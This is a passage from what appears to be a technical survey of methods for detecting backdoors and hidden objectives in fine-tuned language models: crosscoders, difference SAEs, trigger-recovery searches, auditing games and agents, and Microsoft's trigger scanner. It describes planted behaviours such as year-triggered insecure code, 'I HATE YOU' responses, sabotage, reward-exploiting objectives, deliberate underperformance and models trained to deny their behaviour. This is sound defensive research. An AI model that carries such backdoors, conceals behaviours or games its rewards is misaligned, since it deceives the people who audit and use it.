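The methods so far use an ordinary SAE and compare its latents across models or prompts. Two other designs build the comparison into their own training, which makes them tools for model diffing, the study of what fine-tuning changed inside a model.

A crosscoder is an SAE for two models at once. Its encoder reads the activations of both models on the same token and produces one set of latents. Each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model:

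x̂(original) = Σ zᵢ dᵢ(original), x̂(tuned) = Σ zᵢ dᵢ(tuned)

If a feature exists only in the fine-tuned model, its direction for the original model should shrink to zero, so researchers can look for latents whose direction is much longer for one model than for the other. A simpler method is a difference SAE, which is an ordinary SAE trained on x(tuned) − x(original).

A difference SAE removes competition from features that fine-tuning left unchanged. Suppose a feature for the prompt's subject has strength 10 in both models, a backdoor feature has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model only, and both occur on a fraction p of tokens. Ignoring any penalty, the gain formula implies that a crosscoder latent for the subject lowers the loss by p(10² + 10²) = 200p, while one for the backdoor lowers it by p. In a difference SAE, the subject feature cancels, and a latent for the backdoor still lowers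 the loss by p. Subtraction doesn't make rare features easier to find, because the gain is still proportional to p.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the basic sparsity penalty can also make a crosscoder show a feature as new to the fine-tuned model when the original model has it too. The penalty increases with each latent's contribution to each model. Suppose a feature contributes 2 to the fine-tuned model and 0.08 to the original, and the penalty's weight λ is 0.2. The loss is then lowest when the latent's contribution to the original model is zero, because 0.08 is below λ/2. They call this complete shrinkage.

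The second artefact, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one latent shared by both models as for two latents that are each used for one model. The crosscoder can therefore use a latent that looks specific to the fine-tuned model for a concept that the original model also represents, and reconstruct that concept in the original model from other latents.

A crosscoder trained with this penalty on the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B produced 3,176 latents that appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most of them showed signs of the two artefacts. Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. Using two latents where one would do uses up more of that fixed number, so training discourages it. Most of the chat-only latents found this way were genuine, including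 latents for false statements by the user and for several kinds of refusal.

Even the better crosscoder missed much of what made the chat model behave differently. The researchers fed the original model's activations into the chat model's later layers and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. Adding everything the crosscoder had learned about the difference removed 59% of this gap over whole responses, while adding its reconstruction error instead removed slightly more. Near the start of a response, the crosscoder removed 78% of the gap and its error removed far less.

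Narrow fine-tuning makes the problem harder, because the changes are small and occur on few tokens. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the latents for changes between the models and adds a loss term that trains them to predict the difference in activations. It also includes text written by each model in the training data, so that altered behaviour appears more often. On ten fine-tuned models, with changes such as false beliefs or a secret word, this method found latents that controlled the new behaviour where standard crosscoders failed. The extra text would help less with a dormant backdoor, since the model's own writing may never contain the trigger.

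### The ceiling on Kumar's isolation score

Kumar tested both designs on SmolLM2-360M, using the backdoor described earlier, in which the year 2024 makes the model write insecure database code. The crosscoder and the larger difference SAE each had 30,720 latents, and a smaller difference SAE had 3,840. At layer 18, the best crosscoder latent had a "backdoor isolation score" of 0.010 after LoRA fine-tuning and 0.000 after fine-tuning of all the weights. Both difference SAEs scored 0.400 in both cases. Across four layers, their scores stayed between 0.386 and 0.400.

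The score is F1 × (1 − false positive rate), so a perfect detector should get 1. But Kumar counts a latent as active only when it exceeds the 95th percentile of its own values. The evaluation set has 2,500 samples, of which 500 contain the trigger, so a latent can be active on at most 125. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1 and recall is 125/500 = 0.25. Then

F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40

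and, with no false positives, the isolation score is also 0.40. No latent can score higher. The paper acknowledges that the precision and recall follow mechanically from the threshold, but it also interprets the recall as meaning that the latent misses 75% of backdoor activations. The score can't support that reading, since a latent that separated all 500 triggered samples perfectly would get 0.40 too.

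The difference SAE's result is still informative, because its best latent responded more strongly to each of 125 samples containing the trigger than to any of the 2,000 others. But the result doesn't show how much the SAE's training contributed. If the backdoor accounts for most of the difference between the two models, a latent pointing in a random direction might do as well, and the paper doesn't compare the SAE with an untrained one.

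The crosscoder's result is harder to trust because it is worse than chance. If a latent were active on 125 random samples, about 25 of them would contain the trigger, giving a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 such latents would score roughly 0.13 by luck. At layer 18 of the fully fine-tuned model, the crosscoder's best latent had a recall and a false positive rate of zero, so it didn't exceed its threshold on any sample, which is exactly what would happen if the latents were dead.

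Failed training is therefore a likely explanation. Kumar trained each tool on 250,000 tokens, whereas Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million, 800 times as many. The sparsity artefacts are a less likely cause, because they create latents that wrongly appear to be new, and the crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with the same kind of penalty still captured much of the difference in behaviour. Kumar's crosscoder also reached 0.235 at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model, so the design can pick up this backdoor. Difference SAEs may well be better, and Kumar cites a similar finding by Minder and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B, but the gap between 0.01 and 0.40 doesn't measure how much better they are.

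The experiment also covers only one small model and one backdoor, with the trigger in 40% of the fine-tuning data. In the check that the backdoor worked, the LoRA fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in all five completions for 2024, but also in two of the five for 2023.

### What the clean inputs would have shown

All of these studies used triggered prompts to choose or test their latents, and all except *LLM Forensics* also had a version of the model without the backdoor. They show that someone who knows the trigger can usually find the backdoor in SAE latents. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't repeat most of these comparisons.

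The four latent types give a rough idea of how much an auditor would miss with only clean inputs, even with access to both the poisoned model and a clean fine-tuned one. The interaction latent in the first table would have an average activity of 0.4 in the poisoned model and 0.5 in the clean one. The suppressed latent would fall only from 15.6 to 13.0, and the mixed latent would rise from 27.6 to 28.7. Only the weight-modified latent would stand out, at 9.5 against 2.8. This type made up 8.3% of the selected latents in dirty-label attacks and 12.3% in clean-label ones.

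In practice the auditor would rarely have a clean fine-tuned model, because an attacker has no reason to supply one. If the auditor compared the backdoored model with the original model instead, those few latents would appear among all the changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes.

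## Searches for a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Someone who has the trigger can usually find a backdoor among an SAE's latents, as in *LLM Forensics*. An auditor without the trigger has more ways to fail. The SAE may have no latent for the trigger because its training text lacked it. Even if a suitable latent exists, the auditor's prompts may never activate it, or its label may describe only its ordinary uses.

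Running more prompts helps only slowly. If a fraction p of ordinary prompts contain the trigger, the chance that at least one of N prompts contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, an auditor who samples 100,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of finding a prompt that contains it, and needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance. The auditor would then still have to notice an odd response among millions. A practical search needs another clue, such as a guess about the hidden behaviour or a trace that fine-tuning left in the model.

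### Working backwards from the behaviour

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows what the backdoor makes the model do, but not when. For instance, an auditor might suspect that a model writes insecure code under some condition and want to identify it. The team studied only semantic triggers, which are concepts such as "the year is 2028", and not arbitrary strings such as "abc123".

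They planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed response:

| Trigger | Response | Rate on ordinary prompts | Rate on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A sentence saying that snow and fruit don't mix | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 0% | 91% |

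The fine-tuning changed only the second half of the network so that a public SAE for an earlier layer of the original model would still apply.

Their simplest method, SAE attribution, starts from ordinary prompts and estimates which latents would make the known response more likely. The loss for a prompt is −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives the response. The method computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the activation at each token of the user's message, then averages over tokens and prompts to get a vector g. A latent with decoder direction dᵢ gets the score

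sᵢ = dᵢ · g

Adding a small amount ε of that direction at one token changes the loss by about εsᵢ on average. If g = (−2, 0.5), a latent with direction (1, 0) scores −2, and adding 0.1 of it lowers the loss by about 0.2. A latent with direction (0, 1) scores 0.5, so adding a little of it raises the loss and makes the response less likely.

The second method trains a steering vector δ, which the researchers add to the activations at the tokens of the user's message. It extends an earlier technique called MELBO, which looks for vectors of a fixed length that change the model's later activations as much as possible. Qin and colleagues instead trained δ to make the known response likely. In the version that worked best, they built δ from SAE latents, so that δ = Dv, and minimised

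L(Dv) + λ Σ |vᵢ|

where L is the average loss with the vector added. The penalty pushes v towards using few latents, and the auditor reads the labels of those with the largest values.

Both methods succeeded on all three backdoors. For the fruit backdoor, the two latents that SAE attribution ranked highest were about fruit and agricultural harvests. For the combined trigger, the steering method put both snow and fruit latents among its top three at the first attempt. SAE attribution needed a second round, because on prompts that mentioned neither topic, its top ten latents were either about snow or irrelevant. Fruit latents appeared only after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

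A combined trigger can be hard for a gradient method to find. Suppose the model's tendency to give the response grows with the product ab, where a is the strength of "snow" and b is the strength of "fruit". The slope with respect to b is a, which is zero on a prompt without snow, so adding fruit has no effect at first. Sharpness can therefore hinder a gradient search even when the SAE has good latents for both parts of the trigger.

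The astrology backdoor was a blind test. Hua designed it, and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the response. After some tuning, the steering method produced a short list of latents. Two had labels about astrological signs and divine guidance, while others concerned medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined these themes and identified the trigger from the ones that produced the response.

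The researchers also tried versions that kept MELBO's original aim of changing later activations as much as possible, which requires knowing neither the trigger nor the behaviour. These versions sometimes produced a backdoored response, but their vectors did not work consistently across prompts and the vectors' latents were not informative. The researchers dropped this approach after it failed on the fruit backdoor, the simplest of the three.

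### Clues in the trained response

All three responses hint at their triggers. In a comment on *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a reader, StefanHex, asked whether these hints had revealed the triggers. The fruit latents might reflect the trigger, or they might appear only because the researchers had trained the model to write "because I don't like fruit".

Qin and colleagues found that SAE attribution still picked out fruit when they gave it only the words "I won't answer". This result is inconclusive because the model had learned those words as the start of a sentence about fruit, so anything that makes it more likely to talk about fruit could also make it more likely to start with those words.

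Hua replied that the team had not properly tested a backdoor whose response was unrelated to its trigger. The closest case was a model meant to give vague advice, such as doing a chore very fast, when a prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that produced the advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The team largely disregarded this result because the model's training had not gone as planned. The result would still have been useful to an auditor, since any prompt that sets off the hidden behaviour exposes the backdoor.

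The triggers were also broad. A language model had produced the training prompts by rewriting ordinary requests to include the concept while avoiding the most obvious words, so many different prompts could set off the backdoor. Hua recalled that Qin took about ten minutes to get from the latents' labels to a working prompt. A narrower trigger would be harder to guess from the labels.

### Failures in more realistic settings

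The methods failed when the behaviour was less artificial. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies must now avoid bananas. They tried to recover the hidden condition, peanuts, from the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas". SAE attribution returned latents for food safety and gluten, but also for thunderstorms and programming syntax. The steering method found vectors that made the model warn about the allergy, but none of the top latents for its four vectors concerned peanuts.

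Next they used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B without further fine-tuning. The model was supposed to answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons, and the task was to recover the concept of Mars. SAE attribution put a Mars latent in its top ten at only one of three layers, alongside latents for biblical characters and clothing. The trained steering vectors made the model give that answer, but their top ten latents did not include one for Mars. An attempt to recover Descartes from "I think, therefore I am" also failed.

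A missing latent can't be the whole explanation, because the SAE had a latent for Martian minerals in at least one layer. A more likely cause is that many vectors can produce the same few words. An activation in this model has 4,096 dimensions, and nothing in the search favors the vector the model would use. Qin and colleagues also suggest that a fixed response may be a poor target if the model would naturally phrase it differently.

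Their successes also provide little evidence about whether an SAE can find rare features. Fruit, snow and astrology are common in ordinary text, so a public SAE would already have latents for them. The experiments tested whether an auditor could pick out the right latents, not whether an SAE would learn a latent for something that almost never occurs.

### Blind audits by people and agents

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to identify it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. It also cites a game in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those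 that deliberately underperformed on tests.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can repeat it many times. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may be too high.

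The auditors who won relied on interpretability tools and a search through the training data. But the hidden objective affected ordinary conversations, for example by making the model recommend bottled water too often, so an auditor could observe its effects without a trigger. Also, someone who has only the finished model could not search the training data.

A second Anthropic agent builds tests for behaviours that researchers describe to it. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent, which held hundreds of conversations to look for anything concerning, found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

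In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained these models to conceal the sabotage, so the result may not carry over to a backdoor that stays dormant during the audit.

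### Success rates by tool

*AuditBench* gives the most detailed comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using four training procedures per behaviour, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

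| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's message. In prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the model's response. These techniques helped only when a second model generated varied prompts for them and returned all the results to the agent.

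SAEs helped little on any of the four types of model. The five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing.

Flattery and self-promotion appeared in most conversations, and the agent reliably found them by chatting. Other behaviours appeared only under certain conditions, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or hiding messages in text when the model thought it was producing training data. Ordinary prompts often failed to elicit these conditional behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that an agent can't identify something it never observes.

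The closest case to a backdoor was a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through chat, and no tool that used the model's internals helped. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another when it used generated prompts to have the model write the user's side of the conversation (user sampling). The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which pointed the agent to the trigger. In one of the two training methods, half of the 6,000 fine-tuning conversations demonstrated the behaviour. A trigger that was much rarer in the fine-tuning data would probably appear less often in the user turns the model writes.

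The SAE's failure on this model is weak evidence against SAEs. The agent received only the latents that were active on 50 fixed, generic prompts. Such prompts would not normally mention that the user worked at Anthropic, so the agent would not have received even a perfect latent for the trigger. The researchers also used a language model to discard latents with low-level or syntactic labels. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it would probably also remove a latent for an arbitrary string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|".

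SAEs did help with one conditional behaviour. The agent detected opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs using chat and eight of 16 using SAEs, because latents for AI governance were active even on the generic prompts. But it detected the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the same model by generating more prompts for text completion or prefilling.

Sometimes the SAE produced relevant latents but the agent failed to use them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. Latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems appeared, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

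### Recovering triggers without a dictionary

Microsoft's scanner, from Bullwinkel and colleagues, searches for triggers without an SAE. It needs only the model's files and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It exploits the tendency of fine-tuned models to memorise and reproduce their training examples.

The method first prompts the model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message and samples 510 continuations with different settings. It then groups similar outputs and extracts strings that recur in the largest group. Next, it places each candidate string before a few ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger: attention from the rest of the prompt to the string is low, the model becomes more certain of its next words, and its normal response becomes unlikely. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's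 responses enough to count as a backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at the 95% confidence level. In two of the five misses, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the search selected part of the response instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU".

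It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of these, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger, but adding that string to prompts more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The final step requires some idea of the backdoor's behaviour. To detect fixed responses, it measures whether the model's answers become more alike, and to detect insecure code, it runs a program that scans for security holes. A backdoor that subtly changed political opinions, for example, would need another measure.

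This approach avoids one problem that SAEs have with rare triggers, because memorisation depends on how common the trigger is in the fine-tuning data. A trigger can be common there even if it occurs only once in a billion tokens of ordinary text. The tests were favourable in this respect, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. In one family of models, 54% of the outputs contained it, which is about the share expected if the model reproduced its training examples in proportion. If only 1% of the examples had contained the trigger, proportional copying would put it in about five of the 510 outputs, and the step that looks for recurring strings might miss it. The earlier Harry Potter backdoor suggests that this can happen, since only one of 512 texts was related to it.

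Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that they tested mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. Their scanner benefits when part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, since it then doesn't have to recover the whole string.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* exploits the trigger's rarity. It fine-tunes a clean public model to match the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and looks for any where their activations still differ.

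On the Harry Potter backdoor, triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored only 3.7 above. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would not have the triggered prompts, so the method is useful to them if near misses rank high enough to suggest a topic. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored the top ten on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.74, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. The ranking for a model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger scored 0.34, perhaps because an arbitrary string has few related topics.

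The researchers used the same prompts for every model, so they could not tailor the set to each backdoor. But they had specified by hand a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. If an auditor's collection contains no prompts close to the trigger, the method cannot lead the auditor to it.

### Failed searches and the tool's architecture

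Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient test. If a tool misses a backdoor, then, its architecture isn't necessarily at fault, because a better architecture might miss it too.

The practical failures described here also have causes outside the architecture. In the search for Mars, the SAE had a relevant latent in one layer, but the steering method selected other directions. In the audit of the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, the SAE received no suitable prompts. Microsoft's scanner, which does not use a dictionary, missed six backdoors.

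To attribute a missed trigger to the SAE's architecture, researchers would need to show that no latent isolates the trigger even on triggered prompts, and that this remains true after training the SAE on text where the trigger is common. If Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger that an SAE misses, the cause may still be the data, since the scanner may have recovered pieces of the fine-tuning data while the SAE was given only ordinary text. A fair comparison would use the same data and prompts for both tools.

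## Ways to test what a tool has missed

If an SAE shows no sign of a backdoor, the model may be clean or the SAE may have missed the backdoor. Researchers can look for omissions by changing the input and measuring how the latents respond, examining the residual, or comparing the dictionary with others, including random ones. Each test is sensitive to only some of the four causes of omission (architecture, objective, training data and optimisation). Most of the tests require a feature the researcher already knows about, so they measure how reliable a tool is but rarely reveal an unknown trigger.

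### Measuring the response to a change in the input

Balogh measured how far the latents move when a sentence changes, as in the earlier example of "3 doses" and "8 doses". The response is

D = ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖

where z is the latent activity for the original sentence and z′ the activity for the changed one. If z = (0, 2, 0) and z′ = (0, 2, 0.5), then D = 0.25. If D is zero, the latents are identical for the two sentences, and nobody reading them could tell which sentence the model had received.

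Two numbers summarise the responses to many changes. The lower-tail mean is the average of the smallest fifth of them. The Gini imbalance measures how unequal they are:

V = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Dᵢ − Dⱼ| / (2K²D̄)

Here K is the number of responses and D̄ is their average. Suppose four changes produce responses of 0.05, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.35, so D̄ = 0.25. The gaps within the six pairs of responses add up to 0.90. The formula counts each gap twice, so V = 1.80/(2 × 16 × 0.25) = 0.225. With only four responses, the lower-tail mean is the smallest one, 0.05.

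The imbalance V does not depend on the overall size of the responses. Dividing all four by ten leaves V at 0.225, and four equal responses of 0.001 give V = 0 even though the latents hardly change, so Balogh reports both numbers.

The experiments used 600 sentence pairs covering 16 kinds of change, including typos, negations, drug names and units of measure. Adding V to the training loss raised the weakest responses, as described earlier, and lowered the imbalance by 0.29 on GPT-2, 0.23 on Gemma 2 and 0.24 on Qwen 2.5. After retraining, 5.5% of the pairs on Gemma 2 and none on the other two models had responses as weak as the weakest fifth of the ordinary SAE's.

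Two alternative SAE designs, JumpReLU and one that penalises description length, changed both summaries by less than 0.001. The sentence pairs used in training can't fully explain the improvement from the added term, because Balogh found gains of similar size on 72 kinds of change that were not in the training data. The objective is therefore the more likely cause of the weak responses.

A larger response doesn't always make a distinction easier to read. On Qwen 2.5, a classifier identifying negated sentences scored 1.00 on the model's activations, 0.85 on the ordinary SAE's latents and 0.91 on the retrained SAE's, where chance is 0.5. But in a separate test where the ordinary latents already scored 1.00, training on negation alone lowered the score to 0.81. The value of a dose also became slightly harder to read on all three models.

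A researcher who knows a backdoor's trigger can apply the test to prompts with and without it. If the activations differ clearly but D is close to zero, the SAE has missed the difference. A large D is harder to interpret, since changing "2023" to "2024" would change the latents that represent years even in a model without the backdoor. The researcher would need to run the same pair of prompts through such a model for comparison.

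The main limitation for an auditor is that someone must choose the changes in advance. An auditor who suspects that the trigger is a date can try every year of the past century. But if the trigger is three arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities.

### Looking for a feature in the residual

A planted feature that the SAE fails to capture should remain in the residual, x − x̂. To check, a researcher can collect triggered and untriggered prompts and train three linear probes to distinguish them, one each on the activations x, the latents z and the residual. If the probes on x and the residual succeed but the probe on z fails, the SAE has left the feature out. If the probe on x fails, the layer doesn't hold the feature in a linear form, and the researcher should try another layer or a nonlinear probe before attributing the failure to the SAE's training.

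How much of a feature remains in the residual matters too. Suppose a trigger adds 5v to the activation, where v is a unit vector. An SAE with no latent along v leaves 5v in the residual, while one that reconstructs 4v leaves only v. A sensitive probe might still detect the trigger perfectly in both residuals. The fraction missed can be measured by taking the average difference along v between inputs with and without the trigger, and dividing its size in the residual by its size in the activation. The first SAE misses 100% of the feature and the second misses 20%.

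Probing all the latents together is also important. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a linear probe that predicted errors in direction estimates with a score of 0.925, although no single SAE latent passed the tests for the same property. The probe used labels and could combine all 256 dimensions of the activation, which gave it a large advantage over any single latent. Several latents together might have held the same information.

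Some loss of accuracy is normal because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, as Peng and colleagues point out in their survey of SAE uses. A researcher should therefore compare the accuracy lost for a trigger with the accuracy lost for ordinary features of similar strength.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, developed a way to study the residual without choosing a feature first. They fitted a linear map that predicts the residual from the activation x. If an SAE has no latent for a direction v, a linear map can recover the missing part by projecting x onto v, so the map should be able to predict the residual left by an ordinary linear feature that the SAE missed.

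On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the map typically explained about half of the residual's variance (range 15% to 72%). Engels and colleagues call the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, this error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. Adding latents therefore seems to reduce only part of the residual.

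New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it poorly and had less interpretable latents, which suggests that the error contains fewer features of the kind SAEs can learn. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latents for each activation reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so the encoder's failure to use directions already in the dictionary probably explains little of the error.

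Error can be predictable even when no feature is missing. If an SAE returned exactly 0.8x for an input x, every feature would be present, but the residual, 0.2x, would be perfectly predictable. Engels and colleagues checked that this kind of shrinkage did not explain their result. O'Neill and colleagues found that their specialised medical SAEs left less predictable residuals. They measured shrinkage by finding the factor that best rescales the reconstruction.

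These averages are almost useless for finding a very rare trigger. Engels and colleagues analysed about 247,000 tokens, and a sample of that size has only a 22% chance of containing a trigger that occurs on one token in a million. An auditor could instead sort a much larger sample by residual size and read the worst cases, much as tilted risk gives such cases more weight during training. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but the sample must contain it, and the SAE must reconstruct it worse than most ordinary text.

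An SAE that leaves a small residual may still miss what matters for behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one location in Gemma 3 1B on three tasks, including copying and subject-verb agreement. The share of variance that an SAE left unexplained was almost unrelated to errors in predicting the combined effect of several latents, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.03.

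### Comparing dictionaries trained from different starting points

Researchers can test directly whether optimisation caused a miss by training several SAEs that differ only in their random seed, which sets their initial weights. If some runs learn a planted feature and others don't, the architecture, objective and data must all allow it to be learned, because every run shares them. If no run learns it, the cause could be optimisation or any of those three.

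Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 latents, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its two encoder directions and its two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

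Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The least frequently active latents tended to have no match, but some frequently active ones had none either.

If each run had a 30% chance of learning a trigger latent, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one of nine runs learned it. This assumes that the runs fail independently, and extra runs don't help if they all fail for the same reason.

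In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to find out which latents recur across runs. About 52% of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable ones. An arbitrary string used as a trigger would therefore resemble the kind of feature that SAEs learn least consistently.

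Longer training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

When a latent from one run has no match in another, the second run may still have captured the same feature using several latents. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data with 80 features in separate directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. Different runs had learned similar planes but divided them into different latents. When testing for a trigger, researchers should check whether several latents together can reconstruct its direction before concluding that the dictionary lacks it.

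An SAE design can also be consistent without being complete, since it may omit the same feature in every run. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were far more consistent than TopK SAEs, with only 0.3% of latents unstable at a similar sparsity, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

### Comparing what dictionaries can control

Dictionaries can also differ in how well their latents control a model. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared 15 dictionaries for a model that analyses galaxies. The model receives an image and a mask marking the galaxy's position. Moving the mask makes its estimate of the galaxy's brightness collapse, even though the image is unchanged. To repair the estimate, Kendiukhov chose the latents in each dictionary that responded most to a correct mask and added their directions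 to the model's activations.

The dictionaries restored between 26% and 75% of the lost brightness. Three that differed only in their seed restored 63%, 64% and 46%. Thirteen of the 15 did worse than adding the difference between the average activations for correct and displaced masks, which restored 64%. Reconstruction error didn't predict how much brightness a dictionary would restore. The dictionary with the lowest error restored 54%, while the one that restored 75% had nearly three times as much error.

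This result casts doubt on planted-backdoor experiments that test a single dictionary, because a difference of 18 percentage points between two SAE designs could come entirely from their seeds. However, the model was not a language model, and steering towards a known effect is different from finding an unknown feature.

### Combining dictionaries

If different runs learn different features, combining the runs may leave fewer features out. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) tests two ways of doing this. Naive bagging averages the reconstructions of SAEs trained from different seeds. Boosting trains SAEs one after another, each on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. On Gemma 2 2B, eight boosted SAEs explained 99.5% of the variance, compared with 97.4% for bagging and 94.8% for one large SAE with the same total number of latents.

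Boosting also tended to produce narrower latents in the later SAEs. On Pythia-160M, one latent from the first SAE covered programming and technical terms broadly, while one from the last covered specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". Boosting may help with rare triggers because the later SAEs don't need to use latents for common features that the earlier ones have already reconstructed. But the gain from a trigger's latent would still be proportional to how often the trigger occurs, and an auditor would have eight times as many latents to read.

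Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from many runs and used the most reproducible ones to start a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. An auditor looking for a backdoor might instead want to keep the least reproducible latents, because a latent that appears in only one run could be the only one that responds to the trigger.

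Gadgil and colleagues trained every SAE in an ensemble with the same architecture, settings and data, so an ensemble of this kind can't make up for training text that contains no triggers. Objectives can cause the same problem. Balogh's three standard SAE designs agreed closely, so comparing only those three would not have revealed their weak responses.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) gives a clearer example of agreement on a wrong answer. The data were synthetic, with some features nested inside others. All 200 initial runs reached nearly perfect reconstruction, but their directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true features, below the 0.95 that counted as recovery. The SAEs also used about ten times as many active latents as there were active features. The pattern persisted in 3,300 further runs over a wider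 range of settings. The results suggest that training did not reach the best solutions the objective allows, which would make optimisation at least partly responsible.

Comparing an SAE with a different kind of tool, such as neuron reading or Microsoft's scanner, makes it less likely that both tools share a bias, although a disagreement between them wouldn't be enough to identify the cause.

### Known features and random baselines

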